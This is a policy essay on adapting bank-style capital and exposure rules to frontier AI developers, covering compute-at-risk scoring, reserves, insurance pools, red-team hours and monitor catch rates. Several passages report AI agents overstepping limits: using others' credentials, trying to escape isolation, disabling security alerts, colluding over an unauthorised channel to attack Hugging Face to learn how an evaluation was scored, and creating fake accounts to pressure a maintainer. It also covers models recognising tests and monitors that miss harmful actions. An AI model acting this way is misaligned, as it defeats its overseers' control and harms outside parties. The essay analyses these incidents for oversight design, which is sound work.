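The same model can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another, depending on its autonomy and reach. Autonomy is how much the model can do without a person's approval. In a chat window it can only produce text, but as an agent it may run programs, spend money and work for days. Reach is how many users, systems and networks it can affect, inside and outside the developer. A rule based only on training compute treats a model in an isolated test environment the same as one connected to thousands of companies.

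A supervisor could begin with lists of what each model is allowed to do and what it connects to, but the items on these lists have no common unit. A million people asking for recipes may matter less than 400 engineers using a model that can change the company's software. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that trains other models or monitors its own security with a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims the developer did not intend. Such a model might have few users, but it could influence everything the developer releases later.

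The lists also show only what the developer has allowed, so they can understate what a model is able to do. OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, according to Infobae. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them.

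### Company size and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies rather than models. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1bn a year on advanced AI research and development. Accountants already measure spending, and it is easy to total across a company. A developer could divide its spending between several companies to stay below the threshold, but the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice with so few frontier developers.

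This is a sensible way to choose whom to regulate, which is all that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but it would be a poor measure of exposure. Suppose Developer D spends $5bn a year, including $500m on safety research. If the definition counted safety research, doubling that $500m would raise the company's measured exposure by 10%. A rival that found a cheaper way to build the same model would appear safer. The EU's asset thresholds for trading firms have a similar weakness, so supervisors use them to choose which rules apply and then measure each firm's risk separately.

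### Effective compute-at-risk

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, combines three of these candidates in one figure called effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which existing rules often miss, and could later extend to released models. The formula is:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is an autonomy score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the model cannot act by itself and 1 matches the most autonomous system seen in the sector so far. R is a reach score from 0 to 1, measured against the most widely deployed model. Mehta compares the result to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are also estimates but have proved useful.

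Suppose Developer D's model, trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has an autonomy score of 0.9. With wide deployment and a reach score of 0.8, the calculation is:

5 × 10²⁶ × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.6 × 10²⁶

If the assessor decides that the model has little contact with the outside world and scores its reach at 0.05, the result is:

5 × 10²⁶ × 0.9 × 0.05 = 2.25 × 10²⁵

The second figure is one-sixteenth of the first. To get the same reduction from compute alone, Developer D would have to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶. An auditor can verify the compute from chip records, but the reach score depends largely on judgement.

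Mehta handles uncertain scores by giving each one a range and using the upper end. The paper's appendix applies this method to a hypothetical research agent called Model X.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None given | The developer disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | It has many tools and can work on long tasks, but cannot deploy code by itself |
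| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | It has about 400 internal users, but its output feeds into production software |

The best estimates give 3.15 × 10²⁵, and the upper ends of the ranges give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. In the example, the strictest treatment starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X receives it only because the estimates are uncertain. The autonomy range is wide because the developer disclosed only part of what the agent's tools can do. Fuller disclosure could narrow the range and reduce the requirement, which gives the developer a reason to disclose more. Two other measures, how much the model has been tested and how reliably it behaves under pressure, help determine which safeguards the developer must add.

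Using the upper end of the range is a good rule when the assessor knows that a score is uncertain, but it doesn't help when everyone is confident in a wrong score.

### What the formula leaves out

Because the factors are multiplied, a low score on any one of them makes the whole figure small. That is reasonable for the danger Mehta has in mind, a misaligned model acting by itself. It works less well for misuse, where a person can carry out the steps that the model can't take by itself. Suppose Developer D offers its model only as a chatbot, with an autonomy score of 0.05 and the maximum reach score of 1. The result is 2.5 × 10²⁵, almost the same as for the highly autonomous model with little reach, even if the chatbot could help millions of users plan an attack. The figure also doesn't account for theft, which could give a model far more reach than its developer did.

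The word "effective" also needs a definition. AI researchers often use "effective compute" to mean compute adjusted for better training methods. If new methods let a developer get the same model from a third of the compute, the adjustment would triple the raw figure. Mehta doesn't specify how to calculate the adjustment and uses the disclosed figure for Model X. Without the adjustment, the formula, like the compute thresholds, doesn't account for better training methods.

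The formula gives a score for each model, and Mehta would treat the most important developers more strictly because of their overall footprint. Adding up the scores could understate a developer's exposure, because models can be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a highly capable agent with no sensitive biological knowledge working alongside a weaker model that has it. A trading firm's positions can also increase each other's losses, as on Firm M's bad day, but supervisors can use past prices to estimate how often that happens.

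Some arrangements also reduce risk, as a hedge does. For example, developers often use one model to monitor another's actions and block harmful ones. The ECAR formula includes no credit for this, and AISI's findings on monitoring justify some caution. A monitor that shares the other model's flaws may fail at the same time, as hedges do in a crisis.

### Scores that hide a shared rise

Scoring autonomy and reach against the sector's most extreme case also means that a developer's scores can stay the same or fall while its model's autonomy and reach increase. Suppose reach depends only on the number of users, with 1,000m people using the sector's most popular model and 800m using Developer D's. Developer D's reach score is 0.8. If both numbers double, its score is still 0.8, although its model can now affect twice as many people. If Developer D's users double while the most popular model's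 triple, Developer D's score falls to 0.53 and its measured exposure falls by a third.

Autonomy scores also stay the same if every developer lets its agents work unsupervised for a week instead of a day. This is a problem for a proposal meant to detect risks building up across the sector. Training compute is not scored this way, so the formula would still show a general rise in it.

Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the sector, and adds a separate index to track how quickly the sector is advancing. The index combines growth in the leading developers' total ECAR with results from capability tests. But total ECAR uses the same relative scores, so only the test results could reveal a rise in autonomy across the sector. Even the test results may not show a rise in reach.

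A fixed scale would work better. The supervisor could set the most widely deployed model of 2026 at 1 and allow later scores to go higher. In the example where everyone's users double, Developer D's score would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. The Basel Committee's risk weights similarly stay the same until the Committee changes them.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

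An assessor who scored such agents before the attack would probably have given them very low reach scores. If Developer D ran its model in a test environment with a reach score of 0.01, its ECAR would be 4.5 × 10²⁴. If the model could get out and its true reach was 0.25, the correct ECAR would be 25 times higher. The rule of using the upper end of a range would not have helped much, because an assessor who believed the isolation worked would have set a narrow range close to zero.

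The number of agents also matters. One agent and 1,200 copies of it have the same training compute and could easily receive the same autonomy score. Unless the assessor accounts for the copies in the reach score, the formula leaves out the extra danger of hundreds of agents working together.

AISI had a similar problem in its own tests the same month. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but it shows that a government institute specialising in AI security can also misjudge a model's reach.

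Mehta anticipates part of this problem. The proposal sets a small minimum reach score for any model above a certain capability level, so that an isolated frontier model never counts as free of risk. It also requires a new score whenever a deployment's reach changes. Mehta doesn't say how high the minimum should be. With a minimum of 0.05, Developer D's isolated model would score 2.25 × 10²⁵, five times its score at 0.01 but only a sixteenth of the figure for wide deployment.

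Rescoring works when the developer decides to connect a model to something new, but it is much less useful when the model makes the connection itself, because somebody has to notice the connection first. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew for about 45 minutes while its staff looked for the fault, and a group of agents could do a lot in that time.

The minimum should therefore depend on how well a model can break into or out of computer systems. GPT-6 Astra, which got through AISI's hardened network in every completed run, should have a much higher minimum than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did. In effect, the supervisor would assume that the test environment fails to isolate the model, as a stress test assumes that the market falls. Developers would probably object that this gives them little credit for good isolation, but they could earn more by letting outside experts attack the environment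 and showing that it holds.

### Checking the figure against events

Anyone can check whether the 15% American haircut on listed shares is reasonable by looking up how often share prices have fallen by more than that within a week or a month. If such falls happen too often, a supervisor can raise the percentage. Backtesting uses past data in the same way to check a model of Firm M's own risk.

Nobody can check ECAR in this way. Model X's best-estimate score is 3.15 × 10²⁵, but no record of losses shows how much harm that represents, or whether a model with twice the score would do twice as much harm. There have been few serious incidents like the one at Hugging Face so far, and the harms that worry supervisors most have not happened.

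Mehta acknowledges that AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market prices that react to a developer's risk, and that precise-looking figures could give false assurance. Mehta responds that the scores are a starting point, which supervisors would adjust through pilot schemes and simulated emergencies. Such exercises would be useful, but they would mainly measure how quickly people notice and contain a problem. They would not show whether the formula gives the right weight to autonomy or reach.

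Mehta also expects developers to game the scores, as banks have done with risk-weighted assets. To limit this, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's own figure and the standard one, and outside audits. Standard tables would make it harder for Developer D to call its reach 0.05 when most assessors would say 0.8, but assessors who use the same table can all make the same mistake.

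A supervisor could still test parts of the measure. It could ask several teams to score the same hypothetical deployment, as the Basel Committee did with banks and hypothetical portfolios. The banks' results differed widely, and there is little reason to expect closer agreement on a score as new as reach. The supervisor could also hire experts to see how far an agent can get outside its test environment, and compare the result with the developer's reach score. Each test would provide some of the evidence that a trading firm's supervisor gets from market prices.

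Until those results exist, it would be safer to report compute, tested capability, autonomy and reach separately, with fixed scales for the last two. The product of the three factors in Mehta's formula could help a supervisor decide which deployments to examine first. But it is too uncertain to set a developer's capital requirement by itself, because one disputed reach score could change the requirement sixteenfold.

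## What an AI developer could be required to hold against its exposure

Firm M's capital pays for its losses and also gives its owners a reason to avoid them. An AI developer would probably need two separate things to do those jobs. One is money to compensate people for harm, from a reserve, an insurance policy, a bond or a guarantee. The other is protective capacity, which makes harm less likely or limits it, and includes independent testing, security, monitoring, skilled staff, and computing power set aside for safety research. Proposals for AI regulation use words like "capital" and "buffer" for both, which can hide the difference. For example, testing might prevent an agent from breaking into a hospital's network and deleting its records, but the developer would still need money to compensate the hospital if that happened.

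### A reserve based on revenue

In 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed that each frontier developer hold a percentage of its token revenue, the money it earns by selling its models' output, in reserve. The percentage would be higher for more capable models and for models whose behaviour is hard to verify. The following table gives the researcher's illustrative percentages, and the last column applies them to $50bn of revenue.

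| Type of model | Reserve as share of token revenue | Reserve on $50bn |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to one field, with more than 80% of its output formally verified | 1% to 3% | $0.5bn to $1.5bn |
| General model that has passed standard tests and strong outside attempts to break it | 5% to 10% | $2.5bn to $5bn |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20% to 35% or more | $10bn to $17.5bn or more |

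Revenue of $50bn is realistic. Willison (2026), quoting the Financial Times, gives annualised revenue of $65bn for Anthropic in July and more than $40bn for OpenAI.

The main purpose of the reserve is to make opaque models expensive, so that investors favour developers who can show how their models behave. Suppose Developer D has $50bn of token revenue, its investors want a 10% return, and its reserve earns 4% in government bonds. Each $1bn in the reserve costs the investors $60m a year in lost returns. Moving from the top tier to the middle one would free between $7.5bn and $12.5bn, saving them between $450m and $750m a year. That is about as much as Developer D's $500m safety research budget, so the incentive would be substantial.

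But revenue is a poor measure of exposure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an evaluation that earned no revenue, so the reserve against them would have been zero. A developer that gives its models away for anyone to download would also hold nothing. If Developer D halved its prices and its customers used 50% more tokens, its revenue and reserve would fall by a quarter even though its model was doing more work.

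The tiers are also hard to apply. Formal verification means proving mathematically that an output meets an exact specification. This works for some computer code, but nobody can write an exact specification for good medical advice. The trader accepts that proofs are not enough and would combine them with tests of behaviour, which have the weaknesses described earlier. It is also unclear from the percentages whether a developer would set the money aside once or every year. After five years in the top tier, Developer D would hold $10bn to $17.5bn if it set the money aside once, and $50bn to $87.5bn if it did so every year.

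The reserve would have to be held in assets that keep their value after an accident. Firm M can hold its capital in shares because it can usually sell them the same day. If Developer D held its reserve in AI chips, their price could collapse just when it needed to sell them, because a serious accident might lead governments to restrict models like its own. The American net capital rule, which gives a firm no credit for assets it can't sell quickly, is therefore a better starting point than the European approach.

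A reserve of $17.5bn could cover a cyberattack that cost businesses $10bn, but it would cover less than 2% of the cost of a $1 trillion pandemic, and no sum compensates people who have died. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece, argues that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It calls for licensing and testing before deployment. This argument shows that a reserve cannot be relied on against catastrophe, but it is a weak objection to having one, because the accidents so far have been much smaller and their victims could have used the money. The trader also regards the non-financial risks as more important, and chose a financial tool because policymakers can control it.

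### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award against it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the owners of such a company have too little reason to prevent harm, because they ignore the part of the cost they would never have to pay.

Suppose Developer D owns $30bn in total, and there is a 1% chance each year that its model causes $300bn of harm. By spending another $500m a year on safety, it could cut that chance to 0.5%. This would prevent an average of $1.5bn of harm a year, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the owners can lose only $30bn, so the spending saves them an average of just $150m a year. It would pay for itself only if they stood to lose at least $100bn.

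A reserve does little to change this. If Developer D sets aside $17.5bn of the $30bn it already has, victims are more likely to receive that money, but the owners still have only $30bn at stake. If the owners add $17.5bn of new money, the average saving rises to about $240m, which is still less than half the cost. Firm M's owners had $1,000m to lose, more than the $580m its bad day cost. An AI developer's worst accident could cost many times what its owners have to lose, so capital gives them a much weaker incentive.

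In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined which developers could pay a $20bn claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risk, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors agreed to put in more money.

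Those figures are out of date for Anthropic. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2bn, but by July 2026 it was $65bn. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public in November in a share offering of about $81bn. A $20bn claim alone would probably not bankrupt it now, but its finances are hard to judge from revenue alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3bn and a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026. Anthropic had told investors that its second quarter was profitable on another measure, so much of that loss probably came from non-cash accounting charges.

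Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and can't cancel about 80% of it. It would therefore owe roughly $414bn even if customers left after an accident. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left. A reserve therefore protects victims only if the law keeps it out of the suppliers' reach, for example by requiring that it be held in a separate trust.

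### The insurance that developers have

By October 2025 OpenAI had insurance of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, according to a newspaper report summarised by Dawn. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300m is less than 4% of the $8bn that the lowest top-tier rate would require on revenue of $40bn.

OpenAI also considered insuring itself with some of the roughly $60bn it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5bn settlement with authors over pirated books. A business can insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. A captive keeps the money separate, but it can pay out only what its owner has put in, unless it buys cover from other insurers. It also has no outside shareholders who would lose money if it misjudged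 the risk. Trout would therefore not let a developer meet an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

Ordinary business policies may cover some harm from AI without mentioning it, but insurers are adding exclusions for it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 US states by mid-2026. Some new AI insurance policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could exclude every frontier model.

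Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. EconoFact notes that insurers also have little reliable data for setting prices.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside investors, who pay in at the start, receive interest, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A hurricane bond can use a measured wind speed as its trigger. An AI bond would need an equally clear trigger, but a court might take years to decide whether a model had caused the harm.

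### Who would be liable

Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally responsible, and the law on this is unsettled. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that it is unclear whether an agent's action counts as a product, a service or something else. Anthropic's customer contracts limit its liability, but it warned investors that those limits might not hold up against claims over what its agents do.

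The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless. The institute argues that victims could seldom prove this, because the evidence is inside the company. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or $1bn of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and not have acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless might then owe nothing, even if it held a large reserve.

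Fines are no substitute for requiring a developer to hold financial resources against its exposure. California's SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1m (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), an amount Developer D earns in about ten minutes.

### Compulsory insurance and shared pools

Compulsory insurance can reduce the judgment-proof problem by making the owners pay for the risk every year. If Developer D had to insure against the full $300bn, a premium equal to the average loss would be $3bn. The extra safety work, which costs $500m, would halve the premium and save $1.5bn. But no insurer offers $300bn of cover. With $20bn of cover, the safety work would reduce the premium by only $100m. Adding the $150m that the owners save on their own account brings the total saving to $250m, which is less than the work costs.

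The example also assumes that the insurer can see how careful Developer D is. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium. Insurance may then lead to moral hazard, where insured developers take less care because they have less to lose from an accident.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes US nuclear power as a model. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit. Nobody else would share the liability, and each developer would have to carry insurance for it. The nuclear system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has several layers, which NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* sets out:

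- Each reactor site buys $500m of private insurance. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1m for this in 2025.
- If an accident costs more, every reactor in the pool contributes up to about $158m. With 95 reactors, this adds about $15bn.
- If that may not be enough, a surcharge of up to 5% adds about $750m.
- If the money still runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The required cover also depends on a reactor's size. Some reactors of between one and ten megawatts need only $2.5m, according to federal regulations (eCFR). Power output is a far simpler measure of exposure than anything available for AI.

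The second layer would suit AI developers in some ways. They would pay only after an accident, so they could use the money in the meantime, and each would have a reason to press the others to be careful. But there are few frontier developers, and a pool of six would need a promise of $2.5bn from each to reach $15bn. They might also be unable to pay, because all six could face claims in the same week, while their share prices were falling. An accident at one reactor doesn't usually damage the others, but a trick that makes one AI model ignore its safeguards often works on rival models too. Collecting part of the money in advance would make the pool safer.

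The American pool has never faced a very large claim. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, it paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, less than 0.5% of the money available today. It has shown that it can pay ordinary claims quickly, including evacuees' living expenses, but it hasn't been tested by a disaster. The limit on liability also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any costs above it. Congress accepted this partly to encourage investment in nuclear power, but AI developers have little need for such encouragement.

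The larger benefit of insurance may be the insurer's inspections. In the 2025 paper, Trout finds that a $20bn policy would do little to change the incentives of the richest developers, because they could pay such a claim anyway. Trout expects insurance to help more with other problems, such as overconfident founders and the race for customers. Trout recommends an insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally owned by the few developers it insures. Such an insurer could afford its own engineers, and each developer would lose money if another was reckless.

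Sceptics point to insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or rewarded clients for superficial compliance. A single insurer for the whole industry would have no competitors to undercut, but it would still have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, using the same uncertain measures of capability, autonomy and reach that a supervisor would use.

Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cloud providers could enforce an insurance requirement for AI developers in a similar way, by asking for proof of cover before renting them a large number of chips. However, governments can use such a requirement for political ends, as in 2012, when the US and its European allies cut off insurance to stop most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian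 oil.

### Hours of testing and a robustness score

Mehta's proposal, the source of the exposure measure called effective compute-at-risk, would measure developers' protective capacity in two ways and restrict models that score too low, rather than require developers to hold money.

The first measure is cumulative red-team hours. A red team is a group of experts who attack a model to find its flaws. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by a weight for its independence and another for its access to the model. Testers who can examine a model's internal workings get an access weight of 1, while those who can only send it questions get 0.2. For the hypothetical research agent Model X, the calculation is:

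| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

In Mehta's example, a model in the riskiest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The government institute could cover the shortfall in 1,030 hours with its present access, or in 412 hours with full access. The weights therefore give the developer a good reason to grant independent testers fuller access.

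But the developer could also close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own team. At $300 an hour, that would cost roughly $400,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Mehta describes the numbers as placeholders and would give less credit for repeating earlier tests. A better rule would also require a minimum number of hours from independent testers. It would need a way to count AI agents' hours too, since hundreds of agents could log 1,000 hours of testing in a morning.

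The second measure, the alignment robustness score, rates from 0 to 1 how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools when people try to trick it or when it works on long, unfamiliar tasks. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable during long tasks.

Mehta doesn't specify how to combine the results, and an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a model scores 0.95 for refusals, 0.95 for following rules and 0.35 for limiting its use of tools. Its average is 0.75, so it passes, although it often misuses its tools. For an agent with access to important systems, the supervisor should look at the lowest score. Even the lowest score may mislead if the model recognises the test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors this was a "significant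 limitation" on its ability to assess safety.

Neither measure works like capital, because neither can absorb a loss. Testing hours reduce risk only if the testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it. Two developers could get the same credit for 1,000 hours of testing even if one fixed 30 serious flaws and the other fixed none. Testing is closer to backtesting a bank's risk model, which shows how far to trust the model's figures and when to ask for more protection.

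The protection in Mehta's scheme comes from the restrictions that follow a low score. The developer of Model X would have to isolate it more strictly, stop it from changing production software, and give it no new users or tools until independent testers had examined it. These steps limit the harm even if the testers missed something, so they partly serve the same purpose as a trading firm's capital.

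The independence weights should depend on who pays the testers and who can dismiss them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to new US schemes, including a pilot in Connecticut, in which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The essay favours compulsory insurance, since an insurer that approves a dangerous model loses its own money. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk teams. That would deserve a high access weight, but it would not by itself justify a high independence weight.

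### Safety compute and monitoring

Safety compute is the computing power a developer uses to make its models safer. Measured as a share of all research compute, it resembles a capital ratio, and the amount grows with the company. At Anthropic, the share was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% when counting only research carried out by AI, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure covers work such as alignment, model testing, and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). If Developer D used 100,000 chips for research, 6% would be 6,000 chips.

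A developer could raise this share by relabeling work. When work helps safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work. If such work took up another 6% of research compute at Developer D, calling it safety work would double the share to 12% without changing the research. A minimum share could also encourage waste, because an experiment that uses more compute would count for more, regardless of its value. Safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

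*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to audit the figures. A developer would log every computing job with its owner, chips, time, code and data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that improve capability and those that don't, and jobs that do both would count as improving capability. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Frequent reports would make it harder for the developer to pick a week that makes it look good.

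Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a developer tried to cheat. An error that size would hardly matter for their purpose, which is to verify a slowdown in which capability research might fall from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is as large as Anthropic's reported safety share, so an auditor might not be able to tell whether a developer had met a 6% minimum.

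Monitoring can reduce harm more directly, because it can stop an action before it does damage. Soni reports that Anthropic screened every action of its internal research agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions that month. That count excludes any harmful actions the monitor missed. If every blocked action was harmful, the monitor missed about 200 others if it caught 99% of harmful actions, and more than 2,000 if it caught 90%.

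A supervisor could estimate the catch rate by having testers plant harmful actions without warning and counting how many the monitor stopped. It could also time how long the staff took to shut down a group of agents. A requirement based on these results would be better than one based on hours or chips, because a developer could meet it only by stopping harmful actions. It would still cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.

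### Who could act as the parent

Firm M's parent supplied its capital and can be asked to promise more. For an AI developer, the company with the most money may not be the one that can stop the developer's models. The table lists four candidates for the parent's role.

| Possible parent | What it could guarantee | Whether it could cut off compute |
|---|---|---|
| Technology group that owns the developer | Claims of tens of billions of dollars, if its other businesses are strong | Yes, if it runs the data centres |
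| Large investor | A fixed sum | Only if it also supplies the compute |
| Controlling trust or foundation | Usually little money, but it can commit to replacing directors who break safety promises | Not directly, though its directors could order a halt |
| Cloud provider | A fixed sum, or a promise to let victims collect their money first | Yes, for the chips it supplies |

A corporate group that owns an AI developer is the closest match to a trading firm's parent. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and its assets and data centres would let it pay a large claim and stop a model. SpaceX also owns an AI developer, xAI. But a group that uses its models in most of the products it sells would lose a lot of revenue by stopping them, so a supervisor couldn't count on it to do so early.

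A large investor's liability normally stops at what it has invested, so it would have to agree to pay more. Suppose an investor has $50bn, of which $40bn is in Developer D's shares. If an accident cut the share price by 75%, the investor would have $20bn left and couldn't honour a $25bn guarantee. The supervisor should therefore count only the $10bn held in other assets.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example of a controlling trust. It has five members with no financial stake in the company and will eventually be able to elect a majority of the board, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That independence makes the trust better placed than an investor to order an expensive pause, but it also leaves the trust without the wealth to pay victims. A foundation with a large stake in a developer could pledge its shares, but the accident that harmed the victims would also reduce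 the value of those shares, as it would an investor's.

Cloud providers have the most direct control. Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It has also agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5bn with SpaceX's AI business by 2029. A provider could put up a guarantee in return for such a contract. It could also agree that, if the developer failed, victims would be paid before the provider's unpaid bills. The provider's claim would then absorb losses much as a subordinated loan from a parent does. At the $3.1bn a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, six months of unpaid bills would total nearly $19bn.

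If one compute provider cuts off a developer that uses four, the developer can move its work to the other three, just as a trading firm can keep sending orders through other exchanges after its bank has blocked one. A cut-off would also stop the model for customers who rely on it, and it wouldn't stop stolen copies running elsewhere. Several providers sell competing models, so they might cut off a rival too quickly, or they might act too slowly because they could lose $3bn a month. Providers are well placed to carry out a shutdown, but someone without a stake in the result should decide when it happens.

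## Writing a requirement for AI developers and enforcing it

A rule for AI developers could follow the same steps as the rules for Firm M. The supervisor would decide which companies to cover, measure their exposure, set what they must hold against it, add a buffer, choose how often they report, and specify in advance what happens when a company falls short of the requirement. No government has written such a rule, but the example of Developer D can illustrate how these steps might work together.

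### A requirement for Developer D

Company size is a reasonable basis for deciding which developers the requirement covers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic published in June 2026. The test covers developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Developer D, with revenue of $50bn and research spending of $5bn, is far above both thresholds.

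Suppose Developer D's main product is an agent that can change files and settings on its customers' computers, and that 400,000 organisations use it. The supervisor has to turn this into a sum of money. Mehta's ECAR formula, which multiplies compute, autonomy and reach, is too uncertain for that, so the supervisor uses a stress test. It assumes that a fault or a hijacking makes the agent damage 1% of the organisations, at an average cost of $2.5m each:

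400,000 × 1% × $2.5m = $10bn

Both assumptions are debatable, but everyone can see them, and an auditor can count the organisations. Developer D must therefore have $10bn available for victims. It can put safe assets in a separate trust, buy insurance, or find a guarantor whose wealth doesn't depend on Developer D's shares. A 25% buffer brings the total to $12.5bn.

No sum of this size would cover a pandemic, so the rule also needs a standard for preventing harm. It could, for example, require the agent's monitor to stop a set share of the harmful actions that outside testers plant without warning. Suppose that share is 98%. If the agent does twice as much work and harmful actions remain as frequent, the monitor must stop 99% to keep the number it misses from rising. A monitor that stops only 98% has about a 5% chance of stopping 149 planted actions in a row, so an unbroken run of that length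 is fair evidence that a monitor meets the 98% standard. Equally strong evidence for the 99% standard requires an unbroken run of 299.

Suppose Developer D connects its agent to another 400,000 organisations over a quarter, doubling its exposure at a steady percentage rate. If it adds no money and nobody intervenes, its $12.5bn passes through the following levels.

| Day | Organisations connected | Money held as share of minimum | What the rule requires |
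|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 125% | Nothing, because the buffer is full |
| Up to 29 | Up to 500,000 | 100% to 125% | Slower deployment: no new customers for the agent without approval, and no dividends or share buybacks |
| 29 to 67 | 500,000 to 667,000 | 75% to 100% | Restricted tools: the agent can read the newest customers' files but not change them |
| After 67 | More than 667,000 | Below 75% | A halt to further scaling: no larger training run and no new uses for the agent |

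A quarterly report, like those UK trading firms file, would arrive after Developer D had passed all three levels. Even a monthly report would arrive just as the buffer ran out. But Developer D chooses when to connect customers, so the rule can require it to have the money first, much as an order limit blocks a trade before it happens. Monthly reports and an automatic daily count of connected organisations would then be enough for most purposes. If an agent acts outside its permitted environment, the developer should have to stop it at once and tell the supervisor, however much money the developer holds.

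To keep all 800,000 organisations, Developer D would have to add $12.5bn, for a total of $25bn, and prove that its monitor meets the 99% standard. It would also have twice as much activity to monitor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. At that rate, if Developer D ran its agent on 50,000 chips before the expansion, the number of chips used for monitoring would rise from 10,000 to 20,000.

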